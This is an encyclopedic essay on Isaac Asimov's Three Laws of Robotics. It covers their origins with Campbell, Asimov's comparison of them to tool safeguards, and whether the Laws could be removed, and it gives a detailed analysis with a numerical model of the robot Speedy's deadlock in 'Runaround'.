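# Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as built-in safeguards, and the stories in which they conflict

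## The Three Laws and the stories built on them

The Three Laws of Robotics govern the behavior of robots in the fiction of the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). In order of priority, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people, and must protect itself. Asimov first set out all three together in the story "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and used them in stories and novels for more than forty years. He presented them as safeguards, like the safety features on ordinary tools. Yet many of his plots depend on the Laws conflicting, on one of their words being vague, or on somebody having altered them.

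Asimov (1964), in *The Rest of the Robots*, a collection of eight robot stories with his own commentary, words them as follows:

1. The First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. The Second Law: a robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", with one exception, "where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
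3. The Third Law: a robot "must protect its own existence", but only "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

Asimov did not always keep to this wording. In his essay "The Word I Invented" (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, October 1980), he writes "must not injure" instead of "may not injure" and makes small changes to the other two laws. These variants do not affect the stories.

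### How the ranking works

The First Law has no exceptions, the Second has one and the Third has two, and these exceptions rank the laws. Suppose an owner sends a household robot across a busy road to collect a parcel. Traffic might wreck the robot, but it goes because the Third Law gives way to the Second. Halfway across, it sees a child step in front of a van. The First Law now overrides the order, so the robot abandons the errand and pulls the child clear, even if the van destroys it. If the owner shouts to leave the child and get the parcel, the robot disobeys, because the Second Law doesn't require it to follow an order that would let a human being come to harm.

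In that example, the second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, requires the robot to help the child. The robot did not put the child in the road, so a rule only against injuring people would have let it walk on.

Taken literally, the Three Laws form a strict ranking in which a higher law always overrides a lower one, however slightly the higher law applies. A tiny risk to one person would then cancel any order, making the robot very unhelpful. In several stories, Asimov's robots instead compare the strengths of the laws. The laws also don't define "human being", "harm" or "orders", and the First Law gives no guidance when a robot can save one person only by injuring another.

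### Where the Laws came from

As a reader of science fiction magazines in the 1930s, Asimov grew tired of one plot, in which a robot destroys its maker. He traced it to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist's artificial creature kills the people dearest to its maker, and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers wipe out humanity and which gave English the word "robot". Asimov saw both as retellings of the Faust legend, with a scientist punished for seeking forbidden knowledge, and he resented the suggestion that people should avoid knowledge because it is dangerous. He wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers", and he called his human characters' fear of them the "Frankenstein complex".

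Asimov wrote the first of these stories, "Robbie", in May 1939, when he was nineteen. (In 1964 he put the start of his robot stories in 1940; the 1939 date is from the 1980 essay.) John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, turned it down as too close to Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", which he had published a few months before. "Robbie" came out in *Super Science Stories* in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", an editor's title that Asimov disliked. Robbie is a mute robot who looks after a small girl, Gloria Weston. Gloria's mother distrusts the machine. Her father answers that it cannot help being faithful and kind, since its makers built it that way. The original story states no Law, but Asimov later picked out the father's answer as his first hint of one. *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) quotes a similar remark from the 1980 essay, that Asimov's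 robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

On 23 December 1940, Asimov discussed a new story with Campbell. According to the critic Alexei Panshin, excerpted on the readers' website 1000Kitap, Campbell told him that "there are three rules that robots have to follow". They can't harm human beings, they have to obey orders without doing harm, and they have to protect themselves without doing harm or disobeying.

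Asimov maintained that Campbell had invented the Laws, but Campbell replied that they had been in Asimov's stories all along and that Asimov simply hadn't bothered to isolate them. "Perhaps he was right", Asimov wrote in 1980. Their friend Randall Garrett suggested that the Laws came out of a partnership between the two, an idea Asimov adopted enthusiastically. Asimov dedicated his book of the early stories to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots".

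Both accounts have some support in print. "Robbie", which went on sale three months before the conversation, includes an assurance that the robot could not be other than kind. In "Reason" (*Astounding*, April 1941), a character remarks that the robots "are guaranteed to be subordinate", which Asimov later saw as a hint of the Second Law. So the basic ideas were probably Asimov's. But neither remark covers what a robot should do when safety, obedience and self-preservation conflict. The ranking of the laws does, and if Panshin's wording is close to what Campbell said, Campbell contributed that ranking.

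The inaction clause came later. It is absent from Campbell's first rule, as Panshin tells it, and from the version in "Liar!" (*Astounding*, May 1941), the first story in which Asimov spelled out a law of any kind. In the 1980 essay, he quotes that version as the "fundamental law" of robots: "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way". The law holds even when another human directly orders the injury. Asimov counted this as a version of both the First and the Second Law. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* counts it as the First Law alone, which seems the better reading because the law limits obedience without requiring it.

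In "Runaround", which Asimov wrote in October 1941, the First Law forbids a robot both to injure a human and to let one come to harm through inaction. Asimov said he added the second half because of "The Latest Decalogue", in which the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough satirizes people who want to keep the Ten Commandments with as little effort as possible. Clough's couplet on murder, which he meant as an accusation, reads: "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive." A robot with only the "Liar!" wording of the law could follow the couplet literally and stand by while someone drowned.

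In *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov recalls that he coined the word "robotics" in "Runaround", assuming that it already existed. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has since found the word in "Liar!", ten months earlier.

*I, Robot*, the collection that Gnome Press published in 1950, gives readers a tidier history than this. Asimov revised "Robbie" and "Reason" for the book so that they acknowledge the Laws. In the new "Robbie", Gloria's father reminds his wife of the long discussion they had about the First Law when they bought the robot. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Asimov also added a brief appearance by a young Susan Calvin, later his best-known human character, and changed the manufacturer's name from the Finmark Robot Corporation to that of the company that appears in the rest of the series. The book places "Runaround" second, ahead of "Reason" and "Liar!", so readers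 learn the complete Laws before reaching two stories that Asimov originally wrote without them.

### The robots, their makers and their testers

In the book's invented history, Lawrence Robertson founds the company, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, in 1982, and it has to sell its products to a public that largely fears them. Labor unions object to the competition for jobs, and some religious groups object to the whole enterprise. In the revised "Robbie", New York has just banned robots from its streets between sunset and sunrise. The First Law is therefore also a selling point, and Gloria's father repeats it to his wife as a guarantee. He tells her that harm to a human is "a mathematical impossibility" because a robot would stop working altogether long before anything could go wrong enough to alter the First Law.

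That confidence rests on the positronic brain, the fictional device that serves as a robot's mind. It is a spongy globe of platinum-iridium about the size of a human brain, and the creation and destruction of positrons (the antimatter counterparts of electrons) marks out its pathways. Asimov admitted that he had no idea how anyone would do this. The physics matters less to the plots than the link between the brain and the Laws, which, as Asimov explains, "were intended to place in words the basic design of the robot brains". Because the Laws summarize how the brain is engineered, a robot does not look them up as written rules, and changing the First Law requires a different brain.

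Somebody who understands the design can therefore also work out, at least in principle, what a given robot will do. In the stories this is the job of a robopsychologist, a specialist in how robots reason. Susan Calvin, the first great robopsychologist, learns as a student to construct brains on paper so that their responses to given stimuli can be "accurately predicted", and she joins U.S. Robots in 2008 with a doctorate. *I, Robot* presents the stories as her recollections, which she gives to a reporter at seventy-five. Her account is biased in favor of robots. She tells him that they are "a cleaner, better breed than we are", and when a robot does something alarming she tends to look for the human decision behind it.

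Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan work where the robots are meant to be used, often far from Earth. Asimov describes them as "constantly field-testing experimental robots and, just as constantly, running into trouble with them". They appear in four of the nine stories in *I, Robot*. They lack Calvin's theoretical training, and their lives frequently depend on correcting a robot's behavior in time.

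### The puzzle story

"Robbie" contains no mystery, but once Asimov had made the Laws explicit, he settled into a kind of story that resembles detective fiction. A robot behaves strangely, and the people around it assume that it is faulty or fear that it has turned against them. They examine it, question it or repeat the order, without success. Eventually someone asks what the Laws would require of a robot in that exact position, with the same information and instructions, and realizes that they require the strange behavior. The robot's brain is working as designed and needs no repair, so the humans usually get out of trouble by changing the situation or giving a different order.

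Readers can try to solve the mystery themselves, since they know the Laws and the plot has to be consistent with them. But the novelist John C. Wright, in a blog post titled *I, Robot*, calls the stories "clever if vapid", frivolous mysteries in which a robot appears to break the Laws until an ironic twist shows that it hasn't. This is a fair enough description of their form.

The loose wording of the Laws gives the puzzle stories a steady supply of difficult cases. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says these come mainly from quibbles over what a term covers, above all "human", and from conflicts that arise when someone has modified the Laws. Asimov wrote that the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" for his purposes, and that to his relief he could always find a new angle in their sixty-one words. In 1982, the critic James Gunn counted twenty-nine variations on the theme.

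Conflicts between the Three Laws were useful to Asimov as a writer, but they would be a defect in a real safeguard. He chose situations because they would cause trouble, so his stories do not indicate how often a robot with the Three Laws would go wrong. They are far more informative about the ways it could.

By the 1950s the form was so well established that Asimov could joke about it. In "First Law" (*Fantastic Universe Science Fiction*, October 1956), Donovan tells a group of drinkers about a robot on Titan, a moon of Saturn, that left him to die in a storm. His listeners know this is impossible and wait for an explanation that reconciles it with the Laws. Donovan instead says that the robot had a baby to protect, and that mother love came before the First Law. Asimov disclaimed responsibility, saying that Donovan was the one telling the story.

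The works that put the Laws under the most strain run from 1941 to 1974. They include a detective novel and the two stories in which Asimov let the robots' duty to "human beings" drift furthest from its plain meaning, one of them an early source of the Zeroth Law, which forbids harm to humanity as a whole. In order of first publication they are:

- "Reason", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, April 1941
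- "Liar!", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, May 1941
- "Runaround", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, March 1942
- "Evidence", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, September 1946
- "Little Lost Robot", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, March 1947
- "The Evitable Conflict", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, June 1950
- *The Naked Sun*, a novel, serialized in *Astounding Science-Fiction* from October to December 1956 and published as a book in 1957
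- "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, May 1974

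## The comparison with safety features on ordinary tools

In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov responds to the old plot in which robots destroy their makers. He points out that knives have hilts for a safe grip, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. He asks the reader to consider a robot as "simply another artifact". He argues that engineers will design it for safety, as they do everything else, and that because it can think, they will build safeguards into the way it thinks.

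Asimov accepts that technology can be dangerous. Earlier in the same introduction, he says that science gave the First World War new explosives and poison gas, and he adds in a footnote that the hydrogen bomb has since made poison gas an inconvenience by comparison. But unlike the Frankenstein tradition, he would rather people used knowledge against the dangers it brings than gave it up, because people who know enough to wire a house also know enough to insulate the wires.

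Asimov returns to the theme in *Robot Visions* (1990), a late collection of stories and essays. In a passage that Mercaba's *Isaac Asimov* reproduces in Spanish, he compares Frankenstein's creature with the golem, the artificial man of medieval Jewish legend. When the golem ran out of control, Rabbi Loew had to take away the divine name that animated it, which worked something like an off switch. Frankenstein was less fortunate, and fled from his creature in terror.

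### Rules for a knife

Asimov works out the comparison law by law in "The Three Laws", a one-page essay that ran as *Compute!*'s *Guest Commentary* in November 1981. He begins with the laws of "knifedom". Nobody would use a knife that cut off their fingers, so knives have handles. Nobody wants to cut with a dull blade, so the edge is sharp, as long as it is also safe. A knife that snapped or went blunt in use would be worthless, so its maker chooses a tough material, as long as that doesn't make the knife less safe or effective.

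An essay in *Robot Visions* extends these rules to tools in general:

| Rule for a tool | In a knife | Matching Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It must be safe to use | A handle | First: do not harm humans |
| It must do its job well, unless that would endanger the user | A sharp edge | Second: obey humans |
| It must stay intact, unless the job or the user's safety requires its destruction | A tough blade | Third: protect yourself |

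The encyclopedia article *Three Laws of Robotics* uses grenades, among other examples, to illustrate the first of these rules. Such examples vary between versions of the article and may be the editors' own.

The exception in the last rule covers tools that work by destroying themselves. A fuse, for instance, is a thin wire that melts when too much current flows through it, cutting off the power. It is destroyed to protect the house, much as a robot with the Three Laws would let a van wreck it to save a child.

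In *Compute!*, Asimov goes on to apply the pattern to the Constitution of the United States. Its authors wanted a document that would not subject Americans to tyranny, that would respond to people's needs, and that would last, by means of amendments if necessary. He even applies it to a person's diet, exercise and job. He concludes that the Three Laws were obvious all along and that he merely happened to be the one who put them into brief sentences. (He also says that he invented them, with no mention of Campbell.)

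The same order of priorities fits a knife, a constitution and a diet, with safety first, then effectiveness, then durability, so it has to be very general. Even the knife doesn't follow it strictly. Any edge sharp enough to slice bread can also slice a thumb, so a manufacturer who put safety absolutely first would sell only blunt knives. Real manufacturers accept some danger to make knives much more useful. If the knife is a guide to the Three Laws, it supports weighing them against each other rather than ranking them strictly.

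### Where a robot differs from a knife

The design rules for a knife are instructions to its manufacturer, who decides once how to shape the handle and how sharp to make the edge. Asimov's robots have to apply the Laws themselves every time they act, in situations their makers may never have imagined.

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the information technology consultant Roger Clarke treats the stories as a thought experiment about this kind of design. He points out that a robot would have to tell humans from robots, distinguish an order from a casual request, and form some idea of what counts as injury. A knife handle needs none of these abilities to protect the hand that holds it, whether or not that hand is human.

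"Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (*Amazing Stories*, February 1942) shows how much can depend on a robot's understanding of where it is. AL-76's brain is designed for the Moon, where its job is to run a disintegrating machine called a Disinto. By mistake it ends up loose in the American countryside, still convinced that it is on the Moon. When it meets Randolph Payne, who repairs household appliances as a hobby, it demands to know where his space suit is and how he can be alive without one. One of the manufacturer's mathematicians has already warned that no one can predict how it will react to so many unfamiliar impressions. Payne, hoping for a reward, tells the robot that its superior has ordered it to stay with him. AL-76 is suspicious and asks for the superior's name, but it can't check the story. Later it builds a Disinto out of scrap and disintegrates a mountainside.

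In the 1964 introduction, Asimov offers this story as an example of a completely harmless robot that suffers from people's irrational fear. AL-76 certainly means no harm. But while a kitchen knife's handle would work as well in Virginia as on the Moon, AL-76's good behavior depends on its beliefs about its surroundings, and those beliefs are wrong.

Genuine orders cause trouble too. Clarke describes a case from "Risk" (*Astounding*, May 1955), in which a robot aboard an experimental spaceship is ordered to pull a control bar toward itself "firmly". The person who chose that word had human strength in mind, but the robot is far stronger, so it bends the bar and ruins the mechanism. It obeyed the order as it understood it, and nothing in the Second Law required it to pull more gently.

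A robot following the First Law must also judge how much harm is too much. In "Robbie", the robot saves Gloria from an oncoming tractor by snatching her up without slowing down, which knocks the breath out of her. If the First Law forbade every injury, Robbie could not have touched her at that speed, but the inaction clause would also have forbidden him to leave her where she was. He has to judge that a moment's breathlessness is better than a collision with a tractor. Clarke argues that robots in the stories often cannot act without some risk to a human, so a useful robot must be able to judge what level of risk is tolerable. With a knife, the maker makes that judgment once, in advance, for all customers.

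The handle and the First Law also protect different people. A handle protects whoever is holding the knife, but not anyone that person attacks, and a better grip probably makes the knife a better weapon. The explosives that Asimov mentions could also be quite safe for the soldiers who handled them. The First Law covers everybody and overrides the owner's wishes. As Clarke notes, it prevents people from using a robot as a tool or accomplice in an assault, a murder or a suicide. An ordinary knife would need some way to distinguish people from food before it could have a similar safeguard.

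The inaction clause has no counterpart in simple tools. People don't consider a hammer defective because it failed to prevent an accident nearby. Some safety devices, such as fire sprinklers, act on their own, but a sprinkler responds only to heat in one room. The inaction clause covers any harm, from any cause, that a robot might be able to prevent.

The First Law's inaction clause is so broad that protecting people can mean interfering with them. A banister steadies people who choose to climb the stairs, but a robot that took the clause literally might stop a frail person from trying. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* raises this difficulty about robots that care for the elderly. The Laws suit such a robot if its main purpose is to keep someone safe, but people also need the freedom to take risks with their own safety.

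A fuse may melt too late or too early, or a householder may have replaced it with a nail. Engineers know these failures and can check for them by testing a sample of fuses and inspecting the fuse box. The First Law can fail because a robot is wrong about who is human, what is dangerous, what somebody meant or, like AL-76, which world it is on. Nobody can list every way the First Law can fail, because it can go wrong wherever the robot's judgment can, and tests cover only the situations that testers have thought of.

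Asimov compared the Three Laws to both a knife and the Constitution. The Constitution is probably the closer comparison because, like the Laws, it consists of words and protects people only as well as somebody interprets them.

### The duty to build in safeguards

Asimov could have accepted most of these objections. By 1964 he had been basing plots on such failures for more than twenty years, and his introduction says that precautions sometimes prove insufficient because of limits in "the nature of the universe or the nature of the human mind". A robot's safety "may not be perfect (what is?)", but its makers will do as much as they can. Years later, in *Robots*, an anthology he co-edited, Asimov again describes his robots as machines built, like all machines, "with an attempt at adequate safeguards".

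On this reading, Asimov is arguing that people who make dangerous things have a duty to build protection into them, and that they generally do. If a pressure cooker explodes, its manufacturer has a reason to improve the valve, not to leave it out. Similarly, if a robot misunderstands an order, that is not a reason to build robots without the First Law. If anything, the duty is stronger for robots than for knives, because a machine that can choose among many actions can do many more kinds of damage.

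In *The Future of Robots*, a chapter of his book *Emotional Design*, the design theorist Don Norman suggests that the First Law could simply be labeled "safety". He observes that manufacturers already build multiple safeguards against injuring people into their machines, and that liability laws ensure that they do.

The comparison with safety features on ordinary tools seems right as a reply to the Frankenstein plot. If a robot is an engineered product, its dangers are a reason for better engineering, and there is no need to treat its existence as a crime that deserves punishment. But the argument shows only that robots should have safeguards, not that Asimov's three laws would be good ones. Engineers trust a safety valve because they have tested valves like it under pressure, and the Three Laws have no such record outside fiction.

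### Whether anyone could remove the Laws

A guard on a circular saw protects the operator only while it is attached, and some operators take it off to work faster. Whether people could remove the Laws from a robot depends on how its makers build them in, which Asimov described in two ways.

In Asimov's early stories the Laws are carefully engineered precautions, and in the 1964 introduction he still writes that "built-in safeguards will be added". Engineers can also change these safeguards. The manufacturer in "Runaround" once made robots with an additional precaution, that they may not move without a human rider, and in "Little Lost Robot" it deletes half of the First Law for a project where the full version interferes with the work.

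If the Laws are additions of this sort, a robot's safety depends on the people who build, order and maintain it. A buyer has to trust that the brain contains the standard Laws, because a change may not be visible from the outside. One advantage is that a manufacturer that finds a fault in a Law can correct it in the next model.

*The Caves of Steel*, a detective novel that *Galaxy* serialized in 1953, gives a different account. Elijah Baley, a New York policeman investigating a murder, asks the roboticist Dr. Gerrigel whether a robot could lack the First Law. Gerrigel explains that the Laws are part of the mathematical theory behind every positronic brain. Anyone building a robot without them would first have to develop a new theory, which would take many years. He calls robots that have the Laws "Asenion", a word Asimov took from a magazine's misspelling of his name. Creative Computing (1983)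 puts Asimov's position more strongly, reporting that a positronic brain without the First Law is "fundamentally unstable".

Safety matches work on a similar principle. The manufacturer puts phosphorus on the side of the box instead of in the match head, so the match doesn't light easily anywhere else. Because the precaution is part of the chemistry, nobody can remove it and keep a match that works as before. If the Three Laws are like this, a thief or careless owner who tampers with them would be left with a useless robot rather than a murderous one. Gloria's father relies on the same idea when he reassures his wife in the 1950 version of "Robbie".

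Because the Laws are hard to remove, they are also hard to repair. Every robot is based on the same theory, so a mistake in how that theory treats harm would be present in all of them. The protection against deliberate misuse is also weaker than it first appears. Gerrigel says that removing the Laws would be very long and difficult work, but a government with enough money and patience might do it anyway. Removing them might not even be necessary. Clarke quotes one of the later novels, in which a character realizes that the First Law "might be whatever those who design robots define" it to be. Designers could give a robot a narrow definition of a human being, making it dangerous to everyone outside that definition without changing the mathematics of the Law.

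Asimov never quite replaced the idea of added safeguards with that of a mathematical foundation. The revised "Robbie" appears in the same book as "Little Lost Robot", and the 1964 introduction came out a decade after *The Caves of Steel*. Readers can reconcile the two ideas within his invented history, because the alterations happen in the early years of robotics, when engineers have relatively little work to redo, while Gerrigel lives centuries later and inherits a whole science based on the Laws.

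A robot cannot decide to disobey in either version. Clarke cites Neil Frude, who contrasts the Three Laws with the laws of a country, which citizens can break. In Asimov's stories, engineers build a representation of the Laws into the circuits of a robot's brain, which physically prevents the robot from violating them.

Turning a written law into a circuit may be the hardest part, and the comparison with tools makes this easy to overlook because a handle is a physical object from the start. In a 2004 essay quoted by Inside Science, Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, a think tank concerned with safe artificial intelligence, wrote that "it's not so straightforward to convert a set of statements into a mind" that follows them. Asimov could skip this problem because the engineers in his stories had already solved it in the robot brain he invented.

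### Asimov's answer about real robots

By 1981, computerized robots were spreading through industry, and people were asking Asimov whether the Three Laws would govern robots once they became versatile enough to choose between courses of action. He answers yes in the *Compute!* essay, arguing that the Laws are the only way rational people can deal with robots or anything else. He adds that whenever he gives this answer, he sadly remembers that people are not always rational.

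This is a much bolder claim than the one Asimov made in 1964. Then he said only that engineers would make robots as safe as they could, which they might do in many ways. Now he says the Three Laws are the only rational way. His remark about irrational people also makes the claim hard to refute, since a company that built robots without the Laws would simply count as irrational, so the claim makes more sense as a recommendation than as a forecast.

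People who thought about real machines were less confident. A writer in *Creative Computing* admitted in 1983, "I do not see how to include them". The same writer said that all computers so far had some form of the Second and Third Laws, although not always in that order. The First Law is missing from that list, as one would expect given the differences between a robot and a knife. A computer can carry out commands and protect its own components without recognizing a person, but it needs to know a good deal about people to avoid harming them in general.

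In *On Laws of Robotics*, written in the early 1990s, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer called the Laws "cute suggestions" that made for some interesting puzzle stories. He said that no existing computer or robot had even the rudiments of them, and he doubted that future machines would either. He also pointed out that a simple equipment failure can easily kill someone.

Sawyer and Asimov disagree partly because they mean different things by the Laws. Sawyer means the Laws as they work in the stories, where a robot applies them itself, and he was right that no such machine existed. In *Compute!*, Asimov means priorities that designers should follow. Manufacturers do follow something like them, under pressure from the liability laws that Norman describes, although they trade some safety for usefulness. Asimov writes in his introduction to *The Complete Robot* that people working in artificial intelligence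 sometimes told him the Laws would be a good guide. An engineer with such a guide can test a design, find the fault and try again, while the robots in his stories have to apply the Laws on the spot, often far from any engineer.

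## "Runaround": a robot held between two rules of equal strength

In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot has to apply the Laws seventeen miles from the nearest person. Its serial number begins with SPD, so the field testers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan call it Speedy. The story is set in 2015, when the two men bring Speedy to Mercury to find out whether it is worth using modern robots to reopen a mining station on the sunlit side that an earlier expedition abandoned ten years before.

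The men find that the banks of photocells that turn the Sun's heat into electricity and keep the station cool are failing. To repair them they need a kilogram of selenium, which lies in pools on Asimov's Mercury. Donovan sends Speedy to the nearest pool, 17 miles away. Speedy can run at about 60 miles an hour, so it should be back in well under an hour, but after five hours it hasn't returned. Donovan has followed its radio signal for the last two hours and marked its positions on a map. They form a rough circle around the pool, and Speedy has gone around it four times.

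The men can't walk out and get it, because their suits protect them from direct sunlight for only 20 minutes, and they could survive just another five or ten after that. In the basement they find six large, slow robots left over from the first expedition, and they ride two of them through the mine's tunnels to an exit about three miles from the pool. From there they get close enough to call Speedy by radio. The robot stops, sways a little, recites scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off again, and Donovan thinks it is drunk.

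### Powell's diagnosis

Powell asks Donovan how he worded the order. Donovan had told Speedy that they needed some selenium, said where to find it and added "Go get it". He expressed no urgency because the job was routine.

Powell then goes through the Three Laws, which he calls rules in the 1942 magazine text quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Law of Robotics*. He adds that each rule sets up a potential in the positronic brain, which the wording of the Laws doesn't mention. This potential pushes the robot toward an action or away from it, and when two rules conflict, the robot follows the stronger potential. If a robot is walking into danger, the Third Law potential turns it back. If someone has ordered it into that danger, the Second Law normally sets up a higher potential, and the robot keeps going.

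Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in its model to make it unusually wary of danger. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law potential was weaker than usual.

Crystals in the ground around the men suggest volcanic activity, and they conclude that gas containing carbon monoxide is seeping out near the pool. Carbon monoxide combines with iron to form iron carbonyl, which evaporates easily, so the gas would slowly corrode a robot built mainly of iron. The gas is thicker near the pool, so as Speedy approached, its Third Law potential rose until it equaled the potential from the order. The danger drives Speedy back if it moves any closer, and the order drives it forward if it moves any farther away.

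If the danger depends only on the distance from the pool, the points where the two potentials balance form a circle with the pool at its center. Neither rule stops Speedy from moving along that circle, but Powell doesn't explain why it keeps running instead of standing still. Perhaps the unfinished order keeps it moving, and the circle is the only path that neither rule opposes.

Powell thinks the balance also causes Speedy's apparent drunkenness, by throwing half the pathways in the robot's brain out of order. He admits that he isn't a robot specialist, and he has no direct evidence of the gas yet. But his theory explains why Speedy circles, staggers and talks nonsense, and the men soon get a chance to test it.

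### The balance in numbers

Asimov gives no figures for the potentials. The following model is an illustration and is not in the story.

Suppose Speedy is *d* miles from the pool. The danger pushes it away with a strength of *S*/(1 + *d*), where *S* is the push at the pool and depends on how much gas there is and how sensitive the robot is to danger. The order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength *U*. Speedy moves forward while the pull is stronger and backs away while the push is stronger. It stops making progress where the two are equal, at *d* = *S*/*U* − 1. If *U* is greater than *S*, the pull is stronger at every distance, and Speedy reaches the pool.

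| Situation | *S* | *U* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Third Law, firm order | 4 | 5 | The robot reaches the pool |
| Strengthened Third Law, casual order | 8 | 2 | It stops 3 miles away |
| Strengthened Third Law, urgent order | 8 | 9 | It reaches the pool |
| Strengthened Third Law, casual order, extra gas | 10 | 2 | It stops 4 miles away until the gas disperses |

With *S* = 8 and *U* = 2, the push seven miles from the pool is 1, which is less than *U*, so the robot goes forward. One mile from the pool the push is 4, which is more than *U*, so it retreats. It ends up three miles away whether it starts nearer or farther out. A circle of that radius is about 19 miles around. Speedy could complete it four times in two hours by averaging about 38 miles an hour, which is well within its abilities.

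Clarke calls Speedy's situation a "Buridan's ass" problem, after the donkey that starves midway between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. He suggests that a robot should recognize such a deadlock and either choose arbitrarily or change something, for example by moving a short distance in any direction, and then reevaluate the situation.

Moving a short distance would probably help the donkey, since one pile would then be nearer than the other, but it wouldn't help Speedy. If Speedy steps toward the pool, the danger increases and drives it back, and if it steps away, the order brings it forward again. To escape, it would have to choose between fetching the selenium and giving up, and then stop reconsidering. Clarke quotes a later novel in which an advanced robot, faced with two equally bad options, picks one unpredictably and "then follows that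 unquestioningly".

### Why the acid doesn't work

The easiest remedy would be to give Speedy a more urgent order. In the model, raising *U* from 2 to 9 sends it straight to the pool. Canceling the errand should also work, because with *U* at zero nothing would hold Speedy near the gas. But both remedies require Speedy to take in a new order, and the conflict has left it unable to do that. When Powell tells it to come, it answers with lines from comic opera.

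In his 1983 novel *The Robots of Dawn*, Asimov describes a milder case in which the robot can still listen. A police robot has orders to summon the detective Elijah Baley to headquarters. Baley, who has the day off, sharply orders it to go back without him. The robot turns away, turns back and finally stands still, vibrating. The two orders are almost equally strong, a condition the characters call "roblock". The original order is slightly stronger, so the robot can continue its message, but in a slurred voice. Baley considers strengthening his own order, but this would bring the two closer to equality and could damage the robot, and the repair might cost him a year's pay. He withdraws the order instead, and the robot's voice clears at once.

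Powell and Donovan can't strengthen the order, so Donovan suggests increasing the danger instead, to drive Speedy away from the pool. The station's laboratory has oxalic acid, which heat breaks down into carbon dioxide, water and carbon monoxide. The men spend hours riding back for it, then have their two robots throw three-liter jars of it, which smash on the ground behind Speedy.

At first the plan seems to work. Speedy backs away from the spot, turns and runs toward the men, who assume it is free and will now take orders. They head for the shade of a cliff. When they look back, Speedy has slowed down and is drifting toward the pool again.

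Powell realizes that they have only moved the point of balance. In the model, the extra gas raises *S* from 8 to 10, and Speedy retreats from three miles to four. As the gas disperses, *S* falls back to 8, and Speedy returns to three miles. To drive it 17 miles to the station, the men would have to raise *S* to 36 and keep it there. Powell says seven tons of acid wouldn't have been enough.

The plan fails as a rescue but tests the diagnosis well. If Speedy had simply been faulty, it would have had no particular reason to retreat as the gas spread and return as the gas cleared. Powell's theory predicts both movements, and he concludes that they have "got to get outside both rules".

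### Weighing against strict ranking

As Powell explains it, the robot weighs the rules' potentials against each other, so a strongly triggered lower rule can match or override a weakly triggered higher one. If the rules were strictly ranked, Speedy would have gone to the pool no matter how casually Donovan gave the order or how much gas was there.

If the laws had been strictly ranked, the robot would have gone on to the pool, where the gas might have destroyed it. The men have brought only one modern robot, so they would then have lost both the selenium and their best means of getting more. That would have left them worse off than the circling did, since a circling robot can at least be rescued.

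But Speedy might also have ended up in better condition if it had completed the trip. Suppose, still using the model, that the damage the gas does each minute is proportional to the push. Speedy could run the last three miles in three minutes, spend five minutes collecting selenium at the pool and run out again, taking about 62 units of damage in total. On the circle it takes only 2 units a minute, but that adds up to the same total after 31 minutes, or about one lap. By the time the men return with the acid, Speedy has been outside for many hours and is limping.

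The strengthened Third Law therefore protects Speedy poorly. He weighs the danger against the order at each moment, and the circle is never very dangerous at any one moment. Powell doesn't describe him adding up the damage over time or comparing an hour in thin gas with a few minutes in thick gas. A worker who did so would either finish the job quickly or abandon it.

Still, there are good reasons to prefer some weighing. People often say "get me that" without meaning "whatever the risk". Under a strict ranking, someone who casually asked for a hat from a burning house would lose an expensive robot. Most owners would want the robot to consider how much they cared about the hat, much as a knife maker has to trade some safety for a useful edge.

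Weighing the Three Laws against each other makes a robot harder to predict. Anyone can work out from the Laws alone what a robot that ranks them strictly will do, but to predict Speedy, a person also needs to know how strongly its manufacturer set the Third Law, how urgent Donovan sounded and how much gas is near the pool. Clarke concludes from several of the stories that the Laws "are not absolutes", and that their force varies with a robot's programming and experience, its earlier instructions and the circumstances.

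A sensible human assistant would have come back and reported the gas, but neither method leads Speedy to do this. Its radio can't reach 17 miles on that side of Mercury, but the robot could have run back to the station in about a quarter of an hour. Donovan could then have told it to go ahead regardless or to try one of the other pools. The Second Law requires a robot to carry out an order but doesn't require it to tell anyone that the order has become dangerous.

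In a passage Clarke quotes from one of Asimov's later novels, the Third Law on worlds other than Earth is "distinctly stronger in comparison to the Second Law", as it is in Speedy. But robots there would question an order to destroy themselves, and would need a legitimate reason before carrying it out. A robot that asks for a reason gives its owner a chance to make the order firmer or withdraw it before the two potentials balance.

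### Why the First Law didn't help sooner

Without selenium, the photocells will fail and the men will die of heat. The First Law's inaction clause forbids a robot to let that happen, and the law outranks both of the rules that keep Speedy circling. One might therefore expect the First Law to have sent Speedy straight to the pool.

But nobody has told Speedy that lives depend on the errand. Donovan said that they needed selenium, as he would have for a minor repair. The First Law applies only to dangers that a robot knows about, and as far as Speedy knows, it is choosing between a routine errand and its own safety. When Powell finally appeals to the First Law, he puts it in terms of what a robot can "see" happen to a human.

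Donovan's mistake is easy to understand. With a working robot, the repair was routine and would have taken about three hours. It became a matter of life and death only when Speedy failed to return, and by then the robot was out of radio range. But if Donovan had briefly explained at the start what the selenium was for, the First Law would have applied and probably prevented the episode.

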